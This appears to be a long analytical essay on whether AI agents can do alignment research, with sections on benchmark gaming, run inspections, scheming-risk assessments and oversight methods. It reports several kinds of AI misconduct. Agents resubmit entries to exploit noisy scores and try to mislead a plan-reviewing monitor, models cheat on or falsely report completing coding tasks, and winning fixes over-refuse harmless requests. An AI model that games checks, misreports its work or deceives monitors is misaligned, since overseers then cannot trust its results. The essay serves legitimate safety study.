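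Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using its normal training system. This is so far the only test on a production model, and the gain was 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. In its summary, the company calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues describe it as one of the top methods and give it a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. Anthropic therefore seems not to have tested the method that scored 0.97 at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of getting the large model's own judgements was too crude, which is plausible.

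### Ten failures in small models

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a broader task. Each team of five had to reduce one of ten alignment failures in a small open model. These included deception, defined as saying something under pressure that the model knows to be false, and sycophancy, defined as giving in to a user's mistaken belief. The agents, copies of Claude Opus 4.8, had up to 48 hours, and each method they proposed got about half an hour of training on one chip. They could not use benchmark questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

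Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each one, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}.$$

They combined these figures with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score than an ordinary average when results are uneven. If a method closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third, its overall score is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 40 percent, whereas an ordinary average would be 57 percent. A method that makes no improvement on one of the benchmarks scores zero overall.

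For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures and had up to eight hours for each idea. The table gives the results from the study's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. A method scored zero if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

| Failure | Agents' best method | Best human idea | Number of human ideas |
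|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% | 0% | 5 |
| Deception | 82% | 51% | 6 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document) | 79% | 2% | 3 |
| Jailbreaks (giving in to prompts that disguise a harmful request) | 67% | 10% | 7 |
| Social bias | 60% | 0% | 4 |
| Power seeking | 41% | 0% | 1 |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 12% | 4 |

On the three failures without human ideas, the agents closed 57 percent of the gap for privacy violations, 40 percent for hallucination and 39 percent for concealing uncertainty.

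The comparison favours the agents, and Chen and colleagues don't present it as a fair contest. The agents saw each method's score and could improve on it, while the people each submitted a written idea and never saw a result. The agents also had roughly 150 attempts per failure. If 150 methods each had an even chance of getting any of 200 questions right, the luckiest would score about 59 percent. The table uses the benchmarks the agents were optimising, so its scores include some luck of this kind.

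The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. They cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. The agents did about as well in 30 runs without a human idea to start from as in 30 runs with one.

The check on general abilities covered general knowledge, school maths and following instructions, but the tests were so short that a method failed only if it lowered a score by more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following got worse with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a summary for general readers, says the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", but the study's revised version says the fixes "largely" preserved capabilities.

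### Fixing the score without fixing the behaviour

The main objection to this kind of research is that a benchmark is only a measurable proxy for the property people care about. For example, a model that refuses every request will do very well on a test of jailbreak resistance, even though it is useless.

Some of the best evidence for the objection comes from Chen and colleagues themselves. When they scored a team of agents on a single prompt-injection benchmark, the team's best method closed 71 percent of the gap. The same method closed only 2 percent of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−12 percent). They repeated the experiment with three jailbreak benchmarks and again found almost no improvement on the tests the agents hadn't been optimising for.

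They reply that several different tests are much harder to fool than one. Besides the benchmarks used in the score, they kept a hidden benchmark for each failure in an account that the agents' programs could not read. The agents' leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. They also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents new scenarios to provoke the bad behaviour and a judge rates, from 1 to 10, the worst thing the tested model does. The methods improved almost all of these ratings too.

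The first version of the study put the reply more strongly: "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The revised version drops "objective" and refers to evaluations specified in advance. This is more accurate because people choose the benchmarks and language models grade some of the answers.

For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues also checked whether methods with higher benchmark scores did better in the Petri audit. Lower ratings are safer:

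| Method's place in the agents' ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The benchmarks clearly measured something real, because methods in the middle of the ranking produced much better behaviour in the audit than those at the bottom. But the agents' work to get from the middle to the top brought almost no further improvement. Perhaps the benchmarks could not guide further improvement, or perhaps such small models could not get much safer. Chen and colleagues say that four methods for each of two failures are too few to tell which, or even to be sure that the improvement levelled off.

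Using several tests also won't catch a side effect that none of them measures. In a week-long run on a larger model, agents worked on ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The highest-scoring method got 48 on the combined scale, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best method they accepted got 22. Of the 73 methods they rejected, 69 refused too much. The researchers caught these because they had expected the problem and measured refusals of harmless requests.

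The reply is fairly convincing for the ten failures in these small models. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to failures that people can already measure, and they did not test whether the improvements survive long further training on other tasks. (*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that where people cannot reliably judge the results, serious errors may go undetected.)

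### Inspecting the runs

People can also read the agents' logs to see whether a good score came from good work. Arcadia Impact, whose alignment team runs such agents, found this surprisingly difficult. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three runs, each with four to six Claude agents. A typical run lasts about 16 hours and produces a couple of hundred submissions.

In the first run, the agents had to teach a model sets of invented concepts. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge, who was familiar with the task, reported that the run had gone well. The team then tried "check-ins", in which it copies an agent's conversation partway through and asks the copy what its goal is and whether it would act differently without a competition. The team found that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, and that another had decided the scores were mostly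 noise and submitted more than ten near-identical entries, hoping for a lucky one. An agent can lie in a check-in, but people can use a suspicious answer to decide which part of the log to read.

In the second run, the agents had to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, so they designed harder tests for themselves and produced a correct and useful result. This was the most successful of the three runs, apparently because they could not raise their score any further. The researchers still had trouble checking the work because the agents' language had become so strange. One agent said its work "completes the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution".

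The third run went badly. The agents had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions are spreading among AI safety researchers, and language models judged the drafts. The agents noticed that the same text could score 5.75 one time and 3.0 another, so they kept resubmitting it. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed. The researchers asked the agents to try new things, changed the scoring, and offered a human's draft to build on, but each time the agents went back to resubmitting. Telling the agents which conclusion to argue for may have encouraged them to cheat. Scoring the leading drafts again and counting only the new scores would have removed most of the reward for lucky scores.

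When Arcadia repeated the second and third runs, the agents used much the same strategies and made the same mistakes, even though the repeat of the third run used a different Claude model. Agreement between such runs is therefore weak evidence that a result is right. One researcher also expected too little of the agents and had dismissed the repeat of the third run, but the check-ins showed that parts of it were real research.

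### Checks used and checks missing

Anthropic's two studies used several of the checks that other sciences rely on, and the second used more than the first:

| Check | April study | August study |
|---|---|---|
| Data hidden from the agents | Hidden labels, but unlimited scoring; two new tasks afterwards | A hidden benchmark, then an audit |
| Plan fixed before the results | None reported | A short paper for every method |
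| Tests on other models | One method on Claude Sonnet 4, with no clear gain | Models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, with gains on each |
| Replication by another team | None reported | None reported |

In the August study, an agent had to describe each method in a short paper before training began, and could not change the paper after seeing the score. A monitoring model compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they didn't match. This check would have caught many of the problems in the audit of 75 AI-written papers. But an agent writing its hundredth paper had already seen the scores of earlier methods, so fixing each paper in advance did not reduce the role of luck in choosing the best of 150 methods.

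A second monitor looked for cheating in the agents' logs and reasoning, and found it in 39 of 1,601 cases. In most of these, agents reran the same method to try to get a better score, but in eight they tried to mislead the model that reviewed their plans. None of the 39 became a winning method. The real number could be higher, because the monitor was another copy of Claude and might miss the same things the agents miss. A Claude model also ran and judged the Petri audits.

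Another experiment in August had no hidden test of the same kind. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score on Petri, compared with 72 percent for the released model. But the agent was optimising directly for Petri, so Petri was no longer an independent check.

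Replication would be unusually easy here because the code for both studies is public and training a small model with one of the methods takes about half an hour. Another team could train each of three other small models three times with each of the ten winning methods in roughly 45 hours on one chip. The team would learn even more by writing its own tests for each failure without looking at the original benchmarks.

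## AI-driven alignment research when success cannot be measured

A Phase 1 drug trial exposes a few dozen people to a closely monitored risk, and doctors can stop the trial if the drug proves toxic. Nobody can safely test a very powerful AI system this way. To find out whether it would take control of a company's computers given a real chance, someone would have to give it that chance, and if it did take control, there might be no way to regain it.

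Researchers therefore study proxies. They test models for honesty, look for signs of deception in a network's internal activity, and train small models to misbehave in order to try out remedies. They also put models in simulated situations. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants inside an AI company and checked whether they would sabotage safety research. They also studied whether the models could tell such a test from real use, since a model that can tell may behave differently when tested.

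A drug trial also tests the same molecule that doctors will prescribe, whereas researchers have to test safety methods on today's models and then apply them to more capable ones. Somebody must judge how far the results apply to the more capable models.

### Errors that survive review

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a May 2026 paper by Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, argues that such judgements could go badly wrong when AI agents do the research. The paper describes a hypothetical series of agents, each more capable than the last. Each generation helps people produce an overall safety assessment of the next, which estimates how likely the new agents are to be "scheming", or pursuing a hidden goal. If the risk seems low enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which then help assess their own successors. The paper sets aside the separate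 problem of deliberate sabotage by the agents.

The argument starts from the difference between crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, and fuzzy ones, which have no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. It's hard to define what makes a picture show a bus, but people recognise buses reliably, so a model can learn from their answers. People are systematically bad at other fuzzy tasks. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible "aether", despite a lack of evidence. Physicists corrected this mistake by continuing to do experiments, but a developer who wrongly concludes that a powerful AI is safe may not get the chance to correct the error.

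If agents learn from people's approval, training removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a set of papers contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and that reviewers catch 90 percent of the obvious errors and 10 percent of the subtle ones. They find 74 errors and miss 26. If training then removes 90 percent of the obvious errors and 10 percent of the subtle ones, the next set of papers has 8 obvious errors and 18 subtle ones, of which reviewers find 9 and miss 17. The research has improved, but much less than it seems to have, because the number of errors found fell by 88 percent while the number missed fell by only 35 percent.

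Training could also make subtle errors more common, since a mistake that makes a result more convincing tends to earn approval. Agents may also make some mistakes that no person would. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py" where the model being tested can see the name. A reviewer who has only checked human work might never think to look at the file name. Later, agents may produce arguments that people cannot follow.

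Direct evidence for this is limited because we only know about the errors somebody caught. Bowkis and colleagues cite Claude Opus 4.7, which tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5, which falsely reported completing such tasks in 29 percent of samples. Newer models seem to cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a cheating rate of 8 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, but on ordinary tasks, where cheating is presumably less likely than on impossible ones.

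A fall in visible cheating is good news, but visible cheating would also fall if the remaining errors were harder to spot. A reviewer is less likely to notice an omission in a paper than a rigged test.

### Ten sound papers and a wrong conclusion

An overall safety assessment can be wrong even if every paper it relies on is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next agent is not scheming. All ten assume the "persona selection model", roughly the idea that a language model learns to play many characters and later training selects one.

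They give no figures, so the ones below are only illustrative. Suppose the odds that the agent is scheming are even before anyone reads the papers, and that each paper's result is twice as likely if the agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, each one halves the odds, and ten of them reduce the probability of scheming to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1 percent. But suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the shared assumption is wrong, and that in this case a scheming agent would pass all ten tests as easily as any other. If *w* is the chance that the assumption is wrong and *n* is the number of papers, then

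$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \left(w + \frac{1-w}{2^{n}}\right).$$

| Chance that the shared assumption is wrong | Probability of scheming after 10 papers | After 100 papers |
|---|---|---|
| None (independent papers) | 0.1% | practically 0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 9.1% |

If the papers' shared assumption has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the risk is about 90 times what someone would calculate by treating the papers as independent. Another 90 papers would hardly reduce that risk, much as adding similar laboratory checks soon stops helping. One good study of the assumption itself could reduce it far more.

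The calculation is easy here because everyone knows what the papers share. In practice, agents also share weights and training data, and their human reviewers share blind spots. These connections can also change suddenly. If a new agent learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at the same time. A developer could base the assessment on a few key papers, but if an agent picks them, people have to trust its choice. Engineers who write safety cases sometimes draw a network showing how their pieces of evidence depend on each other, which helps with the dependencies they know about.

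There is some evidence that safety tests overlap. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 language models. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Good scores on all eight benchmarks are therefore less reassuring than they seem. However, this overlap doesn't show that all eight would miss the same dangerous behaviour, which is what matters for the calculation above. The study also found that about ten well-chosen questions could replace several of the benchmarks, which would leave more money for different kinds of test.

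Critics of the argument reply that people will know AI-written research contains errors, even if they can't say where, and will give it less weight. Millions of AI papers might then count for no more than thousands of human ones, and the main harm would be wasted effort rather than false confidence. I think this is partly right, and a developer who remains uncertain is in a much better position than one who is wrongly sure. But the discount has to apply to the whole collection, because the papers share an assumption. If a reader lets each paper multiply the odds of safety by only 1.07 instead of 2, ten papers roughly double the odds, but a hundred multiply them by more than 800, even though the shared assumption is no more likely to be true.

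Another objection is that engineers can make much of the problem measurable by listing the situations that matter, recording which ones they have tested, and continuing to search for missing ones. This should reduce the number of fuzzy judgements, but it doesn't settle whether behaviour in a test predicts behaviour outside one.

### Asking experts which research is worth doing

When the success of research cannot be measured, the obvious alternative is to ask experts to judge it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this for AI safety proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to measure defences that do well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers for each question. They then discussed their disagreements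 in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the researchers in the other pair only 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. After the discussion, agreement was 68 percent for judgements that the researcher was strongly confident about. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, all with a confident judgement and a gap of at least two points, and the estimated human agreement on them is 77 percent.

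The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, give or take about 10 points. This may overstate its agreement with the experts, because if all 19 models had consistent preferences unrelated to the researchers', the top score would still be about 60 percent by chance. However, Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 percent when it had more time to reason, and it reached 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, despite instructions not to focus on this.

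Doing well on general tests of AI agents didn't seem to help much. Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the best models on those tests, scored near chance. But the benchmark has only 92 pairs, too few to reliably rank one model above another.

Models do far better when research has a score. In P-Zero Research's *TasteVal* (2026), models and 24 human experts designed a series of experiments on fixed problems. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best expert to reach the same score, at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. The two tests differ in other ways, but the contrast is what we would expect if models learn best from tasks that somebody can grade.

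Expert labels can show whether a model predicts which proposals experienced researchers prefer. A model that did this well could screen proposals so that people had fewer to read. But nobody carried out the proposals, so the labels can't be used to determine which would have led to better research. If physicists had labelled research proposals in 1880, when most of them believed in the aether, a model could have scored well by favouring proposals that assumed it existed. The benchmark also leaves out cases where researchers were unsure, which are the ones where people most need help.

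The comparison between people and models is also not quite fair, because the researchers talked to each other before settling on their scores and the models judged alone. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares models' ideas with the research that people went on to publish, and states that a match does not measure scientific merit. A model could propose something valuable that everyone else overlooked. But when experts compared ideas without knowing where they came from, they rated the models' unusual proposals as less feasible and less likely to succeed than unusual human papers. So when models disagree with researchers, it probably isn't because the models have found valuable ideas that the researchers missed, at least as far as other researchers can tell.

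### Judging the work and judging its source

Carlsmith points out that people judge research by how it was produced as well as by what it says. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can check its content, which he calls output-focused evaluation, or find out who wrote it and how, which is process-focused. A scientist who reviews a colleague's paper usually has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right. That kind of evidence is harder to get for an AI. People have to study the model's behavior on tasks they can check, or examine its internal workings, and then predict its behavior on tasks they can't check.

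The track-record problem applies here too, because trust in AI's work on tasks we can't check has to rest on its record on tasks we can. Such a record can mislead when the tasks differ, as it did when software that had worked on Ariane 4 failed on Ariane 5, which flew a different trajectory.

Carlsmith is nevertheless fairly hopeful. He thinks a lot of alignment research resembles ordinary science, in which people run experiments, argue about the results, and test competing explanations. People have a good record of judging such work. Companies also have commercial reasons to solve the problem, because a model that flatters its users or games its tests is no good for biology or business planning either. The aim is only to build AI that matches the best human researchers, and it should be much easier to supervise than superintelligence. Companies could then use those AI researchers to run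 huge numbers of experiments on evaluation methods.

He is more worried about what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or working out an overall safety strategy, where people can think and argue but never see the answer. He also notes that mistakes may do less harm in other fields, and that AI may automate those fields too late for alignment research to benefit. People disagree about which alignment research is good, so it is unclear whose judgement an AI should match. The 53 percent agreement in TASTE suggests this is a serious difficulty.

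Carlsmith accepts that combining evidence into a safety case is partly conceptual. He hopes that, for the first AI researchers as good as top human experts, people can do that part without much help from AI. He disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues mostly about whether people can do it well enough. I am less optimistic than Carlsmith because, in the ten papers, one unexamined assumption mattered more than all the experiments. But people can find a shared assumption, especially if agents take over other work. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that automating the tasks with a clear score would give researchers more time to choose what to measure and to judge whether a method will work on smarter models.

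### Making hard judgements easier to check

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people supervise work they could not judge alone. One approach is to break a hard question into smaller ones. Some of these are easy to check, such as whether an agent ran the test it described, but others still require judgement, such as how far a result from a deliberately misaligned small model applies to the next agent. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of untrained workers could assess new research in string theory, however finely the task was divided. Breaking up a question is still worthwhile if people judge the parts better than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

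In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides which is right. The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument, because the opponent can point to the step that fails. Debate works well for a chain of deductions, where one broken step refutes the conclusion. In the case of the ten papers, no step is broken. A good opponent would probably point out the shared assumption, but the judge would still have to decide whether its chance of being wrong is 1 percent or 10 percent, and the risk differs by a factor of eight between the two. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which Irving co-wrote, says that existing methods, including debate, do not deal with this problem satisfactorily.

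Developers can also train agents on related tasks with known answers and hope that the skill carries over to tasks that nobody can grade. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests so that it gets better at designing experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent will learn to predict misleading results. Nobody can directly measure whether the skill carried over, either. A theory of how models generalise might help developers predict whether it will, but no such theory is good enough yet.

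Tests on finished research seem the most useful of these in the near term. A developer can give an agent the notes and code from a project that ended after the agent's training cutoff, then check whether the agent reaches the conclusions that held up. This resembles the co-scientist's test on phage tails, though it would preferably include many more questions.

The agent must not already know the results. In a discussion of *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, one participant suggests checking this by giving a model only a paper's title and authors and asking it to recall everything it can. Giving the same prompt to an older model, trained before the paper existed, shows how much a model can guess from the title alone. Even if the agent doesn't know the results, the test is biased, because projects with a known answer are mostly ones where somebody found a way to check it.

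Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having one team plant errors in a collection of papers for another team to find, just as wrong scores can be slipped into a set of biopsies. This would measure how many errors get past reviewers, at least for the kinds of error the first team thinks of. Researchers could also give non-experts problems that experts can grade, and measure how much it helps them to use debate or break the problems into smaller questions. The non-experts would stand in for people supervising an AI that knows more than they do.

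### What carries over from medicine

AI developers can follow the FDA in demanding more evidence when a decision relies heavily on a model and a mistake would be serious. An agent that suggests experiments for people to check needs little scrutiny, but one whose analysis is the main reason for deploying a new system needs a great deal. In the second case, the developer should also look for other evidence so that it relies on the agent less.

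Independent evaluation also carries over to alignment research. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how an outside team tested OpenAI's model for biological risks during the three weeks before its release. With OpenAI's separate filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening, though it refused them all with every safeguard on. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request. The team could find this problem because refusals are easy to observe. An outside evaluator who has to judge whether ten papers add up to a safe system faces the same difficulty as the developer, though perhaps with different blind spots and less reason to want a favourable answer.

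A developer can release an AI system in stages, as in a drug trial, starting with a few users and limited permissions and gradually allowing more. This is useful for harms that show up early and that people can undo. But good behaviour at one stage is weaker evidence about the next than good results are in a drug trial, because a system may have no opportunity to do serious harm until it has more access.

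The statistics of clinical trials carry over least well to tests of AI models. A trial with 300 patients gives a rare reaction roughly 300 separate chances to appear, because the patients' bodies differ. Running 300 copies of one model on the same task is more like testing one patient. Researchers can vary the task, but if every version is a simulation, a larger sample provides no more evidence about what the model would do with a real opportunity.

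Regulators can approve a drug without knowing why a company chose the molecule, because a bad choice will probably fail in the trial. A developer using a safety method devised by an AI agent on a powerful system has no such trial, so it has much more reason to ask why the method should work and whether that reason will still apply to a more capable model.
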